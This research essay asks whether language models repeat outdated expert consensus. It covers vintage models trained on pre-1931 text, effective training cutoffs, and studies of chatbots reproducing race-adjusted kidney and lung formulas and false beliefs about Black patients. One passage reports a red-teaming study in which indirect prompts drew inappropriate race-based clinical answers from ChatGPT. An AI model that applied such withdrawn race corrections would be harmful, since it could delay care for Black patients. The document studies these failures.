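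The chess models give the argument modest support. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal representations tended to separate winning positions from losing ones, although nobody had given it evaluations of individual positions. It had apparently learned something about the state of the game in order to predict players' moves. But weak players can often tell who is winning too, so this isn't knowledge that the model's sources lacked.

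For expert fields, the most promising part of Yudkowsky's argument is about the results sections of papers. A model that relies on a mistaken doctrine about a treatment will predict reports of failed trials badly, so training favors a model that represents the treatment's actual effect, at least where someone has run trials.

Another reply to Yudkowsky distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A model can't do much to predict a typing slip, but it can often predict a systematic mistake efficiently by reproducing the process that led the author to it. For a mistaken medical doctrine, that would mean learning the faulty reasoning well enough to apply it to new patients.

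Even a model that has worked out the truth may not state it. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can guess a person's errors and makes them when playing that person, even though she may know better. If a model reads the record of a chess game between two beginners and expects the next player to miss a checkmate, the accurate prediction is a move that misses it. Lowering the temperature makes this worse because it favors what the author was most likely to write. Getting the model's better answer requires changing the request or training the model toward a different goal.

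### Mathematics, where a checker decides

A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. In mathematics, a computer can check proofs, so a correct proof needs to appear only once. Suppose that a model's attempts at a theorem succeed one time in a thousand. A vote would discard the correct proof, but a checker that goes through 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Developers can also train the model further on the checker's verdicts, which don't depend on how many mathematicians believe the theorem.

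Mathematicians sometimes share beliefs that turn out to be wrong. In 1957 Warren Hirsch made a conjecture about polyhedra, which are shapes with flat sides that can have any number of dimensions. He proposed that if a polyhedron has n sides and d dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three edges are enough. According to *Guessing the Truth* (2010), mathematicians believed the conjecture for a very long time, and most of them worked on proving better upper limits. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a counterexample. According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the longest necessary path in Santos's counterexample is only 1.05 times the conjectured limit.

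Santos's result left open a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Under this conjecture, the number of edges can grow faster than n − d but never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. The question mattered for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems by moving along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. If some paths have to be extremely long, no version of the method that visits only exact corners can always finish quickly.

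On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, verified in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls that he organized an online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture, but it did neither. The smallest polyhedron in the new proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI system, so nobody would have found it by trying small examples.

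The disproof didn't overturn a consensus, however. Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, reports that some researchers expected the polynomial conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. A model that imitated them perfectly would have said the question was open. The AI system went beyond the researchers by settling a question they hadn't. None of the three categories that Abreu and colleagues describe covers this case, but they mention "skill discovery" as a further possibility and leave it for later work.

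Another recent disproof concerned the exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999 and which researchers had used for years to derive other results about which problems are hard. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 disproof, an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. A model trained on papers that relied on the hypothesis would have repeatedly seen it used as a premise, whatever the researchers privately believed.

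Some beliefs of this kind rest on little more than failed attempts to disprove them. In a draft from about 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote about the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The known method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and experts widely believed that no method could be substantially faster. Gasarch's reasons were his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed, which he said was not mathematical evidence. He published the draft in Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* in November 2026, after the AI results had started to arrive, and introduced it as dated.

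Before the proof checker Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem into its language, and judging whether that translation is right is the one job left to people. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) warns that a faulty translation could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the one intended. Mathematicians can usually tell whether this has happened by reading the formal statement, which is much shorter than the proof.

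## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

A model trained on recent text has usually seen an old doctrine together with later criticism of it, so it is hard to tell how the doctrine alone would have shaped its answers. Developers avoid this problem by training a *vintage language model* from scratch, using only text published before a chosen date. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, gives the example that a model trained on text from before 1914, when asked what a computer is, should answer that it is a person who does calculations.

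Models trained only on text from before a chosen date give the clearest available view of what experts agreed on at that time. But they learn from the texts that libraries kept and scanned, which may not reflect what most experts believed.

### Talkie, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American copyright has expired on works from before then.

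Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chat model by training it on modern questions and answers, which would teach a vintage model modern facts and manners. Levine and colleagues instead took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge how well talkie followed instructions. After this stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in listicles, the articles written as lists that are common on the web.

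Ranke-4B is a family of language models built by a team of economic historians. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on similar models for Polish, the models have 4 billion parameters each, were trained on 80 billion tokens, and have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A historian can therefore put the same question to a model whose training text ends before the First World War and to one whose training text ends after the Second.

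*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. It was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard Library's collections. For the chat version, the researchers allowed only answers whose words appeared in a historical source passage, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the". They used Claude Opus to write questions for the first 1,000 answers, fine-tuned TypewriterLM on those question-answer pairs, and then used it to write questions for nearly 288,000 answers.

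Talkie's developers planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026 and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. No larger successor appears to have come out by early December 2026. Wilkowski considers the shortage of ready-to-use historical text the main obstacle to very large vintage models.

### How later facts got in

A library scan can include a modern introduction, a footnote or a catalog stamp, and its recorded date can be wrong. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents containing phrases from later periods, but it missed some. A version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also gave some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

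Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their training text, but TypewriterLM's answers still referred to the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to volumes of journals and other series. Library records dated these volumes by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1914.

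To estimate how common such leaks are, they asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question. The chat version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of questions passed on 0.1% of events after its cutoff, or about one in 1,168. When the year wasn't required, it passed on 0.6%.

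These low rates are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because the same model passed the strict test on only 6.2% of events *before* its cutoff. A model that can't reproduce most of the facts in its training text could also have been trained on many later facts without the test detecting them. Luo and colleagues add that later social values may also have leaked in, which are harder to detect than a date.

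A few volumes from after the cutoff date barely change the balance of views in a large collection, so they should have little effect on whether a model repeats the majority view of 1913. But a single page describing a later discovery could spoil a test of whether the model can make that discovery by itself.

### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* history feature and measured how improbable it found each one. They calculated the score in bits per byte:

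surprise = −log₂ P(description) / number of bytes

A byte is roughly one letter, so for a 100-letter description, a score 0.1 higher means the model gave the whole text a probability about 1,000 times lower (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

Average surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. For Llama-3.1-8B, the modern model they used for comparison, surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries and was slightly lower for recent events. These results are good evidence that the training data mostly excludes text from after the cutoffs.

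The measure is harder to interpret as a record of what people expected. Talkie may assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch because the event seemed unlikely in 1930, or because the words were rare then. To study a mistaken forecast, it would be better to compare the probabilities the model assigns to pairs of outcomes described in equally familiar words, such as "the price of wheat rose" and "the price of wheat fell".

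### Comparison with a modern twin

Talkie's developers also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, though it did about as well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Much of the gap was on questions that tested knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The developers suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

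When vintage models were given a few example Python programs and asked to write new ones, they did far worse than modern models, although their results improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. So a model can apply a pattern to a subject absent from its training text, at least in a very simple case.

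In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. They wrote 866 questions with answers from 187 historical texts, and checked whether a model gave the real answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones. The base version of talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time when restoring missing words in a passage, compared with 18.2% for its twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Training text is the likely reason for these gaps, since it is the main difference between the two models. However, when models had to write their own answers, the vintage models could not compete with commercial ones.

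People in the same period can also disagree. One question in the benchmark concerns who brought Western education to India. A British government commission in 1882 gave much of the credit to the official Thomas Macaulay. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, wrote in 1922 that Indians had taken the lead themselves and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A model that answers for "people at the time" is likely to give whichever view is more common in the archive. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the researchers Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in talkie.

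### Machina Mirabilis and the physics of 1900

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla tried a version of this test with an earlier cutoff in the project Machina Mirabilis (2026). Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then gave it the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

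Physicists in 1900 generally described light as a wave and assumed that energy could take any value. In quantum theory, energy is instead exchanged in fixed amounts, and in relativity, time doesn't pass at the same rate for everyone. Before any tuning, Hla's model tended toward the classical concepts. Further training on physics books of the period seemed to strengthen this tendency. Hla then used reinforcement learning with a modern model as judge, and the output of Hla's model began to show glimpses of the later ideas.

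The result of the extra reading is what one would expect if imitation moves a model toward what its sources believed. More expert text made it a better imitation of a nineteenth-century physicist, including the parts that were about to be overturned. But the model was probably too weak to have done anything else. Luo and colleagues tested it under the name GPT-1900, along with other models, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren:

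| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Easier questions correct | Harder questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Most of these questions have four options, so on the harder ones GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Some questions may assume modern knowledge or wording. Still, when a model can't answer school science questions, its failure to find relativity is little evidence of whether a stronger model trained on the same books could.

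Poor scans make the failure even harder to interpret. Software that turns page images into text makes many mistakes on old print. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The software does worst on complicated layouts, so the text from pages full of equations and tables probably contains more errors than the text from novels. A model may therefore have been trained on the arguments of nineteenth-century physics without most of the mathematics.

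The successes are doubtful because the judge already knew modern physics. Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at a problem and one happens to suggest that energy comes in packets. A modern judge scores that attempt highest, training makes that answer more likely, and after many rounds the model gives it regularly. This would show that the model could produce the idea, but the judge would have picked it out. Luo and colleagues also report that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used answers written freely by modern models, which could also have introduced later ideas.

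Replacing the judge with a vintage model would remove this leak, and Levine and colleagues hope to do so for talkie's chat training. In a test of discovery, though, a judge trained on the physics of 1900 might mark down quantum theory for the same reason most physicists would have. A better test would compare how accurately the model's theory and classical physics predict measurements the model has never seen. The score would then not depend on the opinions of the judge or the period.

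Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a larger model would fail too. In Zahavy's view, Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by generalizing from examples, and he could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He had to propose a new explanation, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for doing this.

The history may well be right, but it doesn't establish what a language model can or can't do. The AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, published ten months later, required a new mathematical construction, so AI systems are not limited to working out the consequences of ideas that people supply. But a computer could check that disproof, which isn't possible for a new theory of gravity. Hla's experiment can't settle the disagreement, because a model that small would be expected to fail even if Zahavy's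 argument is wrong.

### Effective cutoffs in ordinary models

Ordinary models can also preserve the views of an earlier year, even when their stated knowledge cutoff is recent. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured how well a model predicted the articles' openings, and they took the month with the best predictions as the effective cutoff.

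For three models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. For the RedPajama model, it gave mid-2019, although the training text included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.

One cause is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. Crawlers copy whatever is online, including pages that nobody has updated and copies of Wikipedia on other sites. The model FalconRW was trained without any pages from Wikipedia's own site, but its predictions still best fit Wikipedia's text from about January 2020. Old pages also have more chances to be copied. RedPajama used five web crawls made between 2019 and 2023. A page online since 2018 could appear in all five, while a page posted in late 2022 could appear only in the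 last.

The other cause is that deduplication software misses many duplicates. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a text, differing only in spacing, in a collection whose developers had tried to remove every repeated run of three sentences. Different versions of an article are even harder to catch, because they share most but not all of their words.

Removing duplicates can also make a model less current. The Pile's developers deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a version without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia from the web made up more of its training data.

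Models in the same family had the same effective cutoff regardless of size, including LLaMA models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Making a model larger therefore doesn't correct the problem if the training text stays the same. All these models are several years old, and companies rarely publish the training text of current ones, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

A model's knowledge of a doctrine could be even more out of date than its knowledge of a Wikipedia article, because no editor goes back to revise old papers. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 pages a year on some treatment and recommends it for 20 years. Then a trial reverses the advice, and every later page is correct. The training data for a model with a cutoff two years after the trial would include 20,000 pages for the treatment and 2,000 against it, so only 9% of the text would be right. The model's knowledge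 would probably fade gradually as the cutoff approaches, as it does with newer clinical guidelines.

### Outdated answers and invented ones

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of wrong answer about the present, *stale recall*, which was once right, and *confabulation*, which the model made up. They wrote 3,511 questions about who governs a place, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company, using records of everyone who had held each position. If a position had changed hands after the model was trained and the model named a former holder, they counted the answer as stale recall. If the name appeared nowhere in the record, they counted it as confabulation.

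Llama-2 answered that Thomas Tuchel coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, but the coach that year was Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the model's stated cutoff of September 2022. This could happen if older reports about Tuchel outnumbered news of his successors.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether outdated answers can be detected from the model itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, existing methods, most of which look for signs of uncertainty or error, scored between 0.49 and 0.57. A simple classifier, trained on examples of outdated facts to read the model's internal activity, scored between 0.83 and 0.95 across six models. Another classifier could usually distinguish outdated answers from made-up ones.

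This signal in a model's internal activity is puzzling because the model can't have read about a change that happened after its training. The classifier may partly rely on clues available earlier, such as how long someone had already held the job. But the wording of the question can't explain the result, because when two models with different cutoffs got the same question, the one trained before the change nearly always had the higher score.

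An outdated doctrine is a less clear-cut case than a change of coach. Tuchel was once the coach, but an ineffective treatment never worked. The field's opinion of it changed, usually over years and without a date that anyone could look up. The study's results may not carry over to such claims, but they give a reason to doubt that a model will sound less sure when it repeats one.

### Disputes that were still open at the cutoff

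Training text that ends in the middle of a dispute contains arguments for both sides, in whatever proportion people had published them. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. A model with a 1930 cutoff could describe Wegener's theory, but its training text would mostly contain objections to it. At a temperature near zero, the model would probably answer that the continents stay where they are.

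The cutoff can also fall between a claim and the reply to it. The training text may then include an exciting first study but none of the failed attempts to repeat it, because those take longer to publish. The model may also describe a question as open when researchers have since settled it.

Search works well when the answer has changed and a reliable page records the change, as when a team hires a new coach. But some systems search only when the model seems unsure, so they will miss many outdated answers, which models give with normal confidence. Elbadry and colleagues report that searching in response to their internal signal gave comparable accuracy with fewer resources.

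For a scientific dispute, search may return the same mixture of views that the model learned from, because older articles are still online and often have more links and citations. Results also depend on wording. A user who asks how to use a treatment will tend to get pages that recommend it, while one who asks whether it works is more likely to find the trial that tested it. Even when the search finds the trial, the model must still choose between that document and what it learned in training, a problem that Pham Van and Tran studied. If the field has not yet discovered its mistake, the newest pages will contain it too. In 1930, for example, many recent articles by geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift.

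## Race-based medicine in model answers

For more than twenty years, American laboratories used a patient's race to estimate how well the kidneys were working. Kidney specialists dropped the practice in 2021, so older papers and web pages give a different rule from newer ones. Researchers have tested which rule language models follow, and whether the models also repeat false beliefs about Black patients' bodies that were never official medicine.

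### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. GFR is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. A high creatinine level usually means the kidneys are working poorly, but a muscular person may also have one.

According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the first widely used formula came from a 1999 study of diet and kidney disease. The researchers included race and justified it with the claim that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". A more accurate formula called CKD-EPI followed in 2009, and it multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter of blood, the 2009 formula is:

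estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, a race-adjusted equation estimates kidney function at about 18 if he isn't Black and about 21 if he is. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. With the same blood test result, the Black patient would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse to start building up time.

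In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version of CKD-EPI without race, which gives both men about 19. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* mentions that the change was driven by concerns that the race term lacked a biological basis and risked perpetuating disparities in care. Race is a social category, and Black patients differ a great deal from one another in muscle and ancestry. Bryant, Healey and colleagues (2023) report in *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* that when Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in New England, dropped race from its calculation, one in three of its Black patients was reclassified to a more severe stage of kidney disease.

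That figure alone doesn't show that the new stages are more accurate. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 formula, compared it with direct measurements of filtration. The 2009 formula had overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in everyone else. The 2021 formula underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. So the error for Black patients changed direction but stayed about the same size, and the error for other patients grew. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, for example by leading a doctor to withhold a drug or turn away a healthy kidney donor. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate.

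Ignoring race doesn't always help Black patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compared one model for all patients with separate models for Black and White patients. The single model consistently underestimated Black patients' risk of getting worse, while the separate models were well calibrated for both groups.

### Lung capacity

Lung tests compare the air a person can breathe out with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Doctors used to lower the expected amount for Black patients. Suppose the expected amount is 4.0 liters and a Black patient breathes out 3.1, which is 78%. If the doctor first lowers the expected amount by 10%, to 3.6 liters, the result becomes 86%. A common rule treats anything below 80% as abnormal, so the adjustment could hide lung disease in this patient.

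The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral reference values for breathing tests in 2023. Under these values, more Black patients can receive a diagnosis or disability payments, but some may fail the breathing test for a job or appear too unwell for lung surgery.

### Nine questions for four chatbots

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions between May and August 2023. They asked each model every question five times, clearing the conversation after each run, which gave 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

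| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Genetic basis of race | Mostly appropriate, though Claude added a biological account of race |
| Calculating GFR, with no race mentioned | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used race in some runs |
| Calculating GFR for a Black woman | Similar to the question without race |
| Calculating lung capacity, with no race mentioned | No race-based answers |
| Lung capacity of a Black man, and of a Black woman (two questions) | Race-based answers, such as normal values 10–15% lower |
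| Differences in skin thickness | False claims from all four models |
| Differences in pain threshold | GPT-4 correct in every run; some Claude runs claimed a biological difference |
| Whether White people have larger brains | All four models correctly answered no |

Some answers defended the kidney adjustment with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. Bard reported no racial difference in pain threshold but made unsupported claims about Black patients' culture. It answered when asked how to "estimate" GFR but not when asked how to "calculate" it. In several runs, the models invented formulas.

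Because answers changed from run to run, a single test could easily miss a problem. If a model gives a race-based answer 20% of the time, even five runs have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of producing none. Omiye and colleagues treated any harmful answer as notable, which makes sense when looking for dangers, but five runs are too few to estimate how often a doctor would see such an answer.

Timing probably explains part of the result. OpenAI gave September 2021 as GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the month the task force published its final recommendation. GPT-4's training text could include years of criticism of the race term, but very little that used the new formula. The lung recommendation came out after the cutoff. This explanation is weaker for Bard, which could search the web.

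The models did best on the questions about brain size and genetics. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have corrected answers on sensitive subjects where the misinformation is well known. Few raters would know which kidney formula is current, so their ratings would be less likely to correct answers that use an old one.

### Withdrawn guidance and a misconception

The kidney formula was official guidance, so a model that multiplied by 1.159 in 2015 would have matched the practice of American laboratories and the advice of their specialists. The multiplier came from measurements, and Inker and colleagues found that deleting it from the 2009 formula made estimates for Black patients too low by a median of 7.1 units. Experts were wrong mainly to explain the multiplier by muscle mass and to assume that a group average should decide an individual patient's result.

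Omiye and colleagues took the claim that Black patients have thicker skin from a 2016 study by Kelly Hoffman and colleagues, who found that many medical students and residents believed it. No guideline ever included the claim, and researchers who measured skin with calipers in 2000 had found similar thickness in Black and White women.

These errors probably need different remedies. Giving formal sources more weight should help against the skin myth, but for the kidney formula a model has to distinguish current guidance from the guidance it replaced. The wording of the skin question may also have contributed to the failures, because asking the models to describe the differences between Black and White skin assumes that there are some.

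### False beliefs and pain ratings

Omiye and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, did so by repeating Hoffman's experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The original 222 trainees had rated the pain of a Black and a White patient from 0 to 10, then judged 15 statements about biological differences between races, 11 of them false. Deb and Rodman gave the models each trainee's age, sex and year of training, then set them the same tasks.

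Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the 11 false statements (about 2.6), GPT-4 accepted 9% (about 1.0) and the trainees accepted 12% (about 1.3 on average). GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the trainees. A rating of "possibly true" was enough to count as acceptance. The prompts described a particular trainee, so the models' scores may partly reflect predictions of how such a person would answer.

Neither the models nor the trainees gave significantly different pain ratings to Black and White patients overall. But Deb and Rodman found that raters who accepted more false statements were less likely to give a Black patient a high rating (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). They conclude that models that hold false beliefs underestimate Black patients' pain.

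The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The calculation combined people and models, so the trainees could have produced much of the effect. Deb and Rodman found no difference between the raters in this respect, but their estimates for GPT-4 were very imprecise, with one confidence interval running from 0 to more than 1,300.

### Stating the rule and applying it

A doctor is more likely to give a model a patient's details than to ask it whether race belongs in the kidney formula.

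Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, had 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals try to provoke bad answers from several versions of ChatGPT. When participants asked directly whether Black patients need a correction factor for GFR, the model was likely to give a disclaimer. It often answered inappropriately when they asked indirectly and as if they assumed it would comply. Newer versions were not reliably better. On 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer but at least one later version gave an inappropriate one.

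In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 invented patients to measure how much race changed the models' GFR estimates. Each prompt gave only a patient's age, sex, race and creatinine level, such as a 58-year-old White woman with a level of 0.8, and asked the model to give the estimated GFR with no explanation. They then fitted the CKD-EPI equation to each model's answers to find the multiplier the model had in effect applied to Black patients.

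| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | An estimate of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| 2021 formula | None | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would both have moved the patient in the earlier example past the transplant threshold. An early training cutoff can't easily explain Claude's result, because Anthropic released the tested version in October 2024, three years after the formula changed. Both models had learned to raise the estimate for Black patients but not to calculate it accurately. Their average estimates were well above those from both the old and new formulas, so neither model was simply applying the old one.

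Gemini barely adjusted its kidney estimates for race, but it estimated lung capacity 0.24 liters lower for Black men than for White men of the same age and height. Claude's estimates were 0.44 liters lower. A model can evidently drop one race-based rule and keep a similar one. The short prompt may also have led the models to treat race as relevant, since it was one of only four facts given, but a doctor would enter the same facts into a calculator.

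### Results from newer models

All the models tested by Omiye, Deb and Han are now obsolete. Newer results on pain are much better. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, changing only the patient's race and sex. Some prompts stated race and sex directly, and others gave only a name, in case an explicit label made the models more careful.

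None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point on the ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain. In an initial study of four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. One configuration gave the same White male patients the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

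This improvement began before Omiye's study. Researchers had already found differences in pain treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little or no training after pretraining. In diagnosis from written radiology cases, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports no significant racial differences for GPT-5, and four small but significant ones in total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 108 comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about five such results.

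Models still use race when a question invites a comparison. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3, which of two ten-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The prompts described the children as identical except for one trait, such as race. None of the models used stigmatizing language, but most chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child on most topics.

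Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the models had learned a true statistic. But they applied it to two children whose circumstances the prompt had made equal, much as the old kidney formula applied a group average to an individual patient. Asking which child has the higher risk may also lead a model to pick one, even though "equal" would have been a valid answer.

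It isn't clear how much models' answers about kidney function have improved. None of these newer studies repeats Omiye's nine questions or Han's calculation on a model from 2025 or 2026. To test whether a current model applies the 2021 formula, researchers could give it a Black patient's creatinine level and ask, without mentioning race correction, whether the patient can join the transplant list. They could then change only the patient's race and see whether the answer changed.

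Some existing tests could reward the wrong answer. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, checked the 55 medical calculators in the benchmark MedCalc-Bench Verified. Current guidelines had replaced four of them, including a version of the 1999 kidney formula that multiplies results for Black patients by 1.212. The benchmark still accepts only answers within 5% of that formula's result. A model that left out the race term for a Black patient would give an answer about 17% below the benchmark's and be marked wrong.

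## Clinical guidance that has since changed

Doctors have revised far more guidance than the kidney formula, sometimes decades after evidence against it appeared. From the mid-1950s until 1988, many writers on infant care told parents to put babies to sleep on their front. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced this advice through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. The American pediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care* and the front in the 1956 edition. He later argued that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might develop a flattened head. Many other writers repeated his arguments, although nobody had tested them.

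By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died suddenly and without explanation with healthy babies from the same communities. In their combined results, the odds of sudden death were about 2.9 times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). But nobody combined the results at the time, and researchers published no further studies of sleeping position until 1986. When health campaigns in the early 1990s told parents not to put babies to sleep on their front, sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70% in many countries. By Gilbert and colleagues' rough estimate, the old advice to put babies to sleep on their front led to 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia.

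Parents and doctors were unlikely to notice the danger themselves. Sudden infant death affected at most a few babies in every thousand, and families that followed medical advice tended to be at lower risk for other reasons. Front sleeping therefore looked less dangerous while it was recommended. The pooled odds ratio is 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later studies.

A language model trained on the books of 1980 would probably have repeated the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, but a current model has also learned from three decades of leaflets that recommend the back. Most changes in medical guidance get much less publicity, so they are a harder test of whether a model gives the current advice.

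### How often trials overturn established practice

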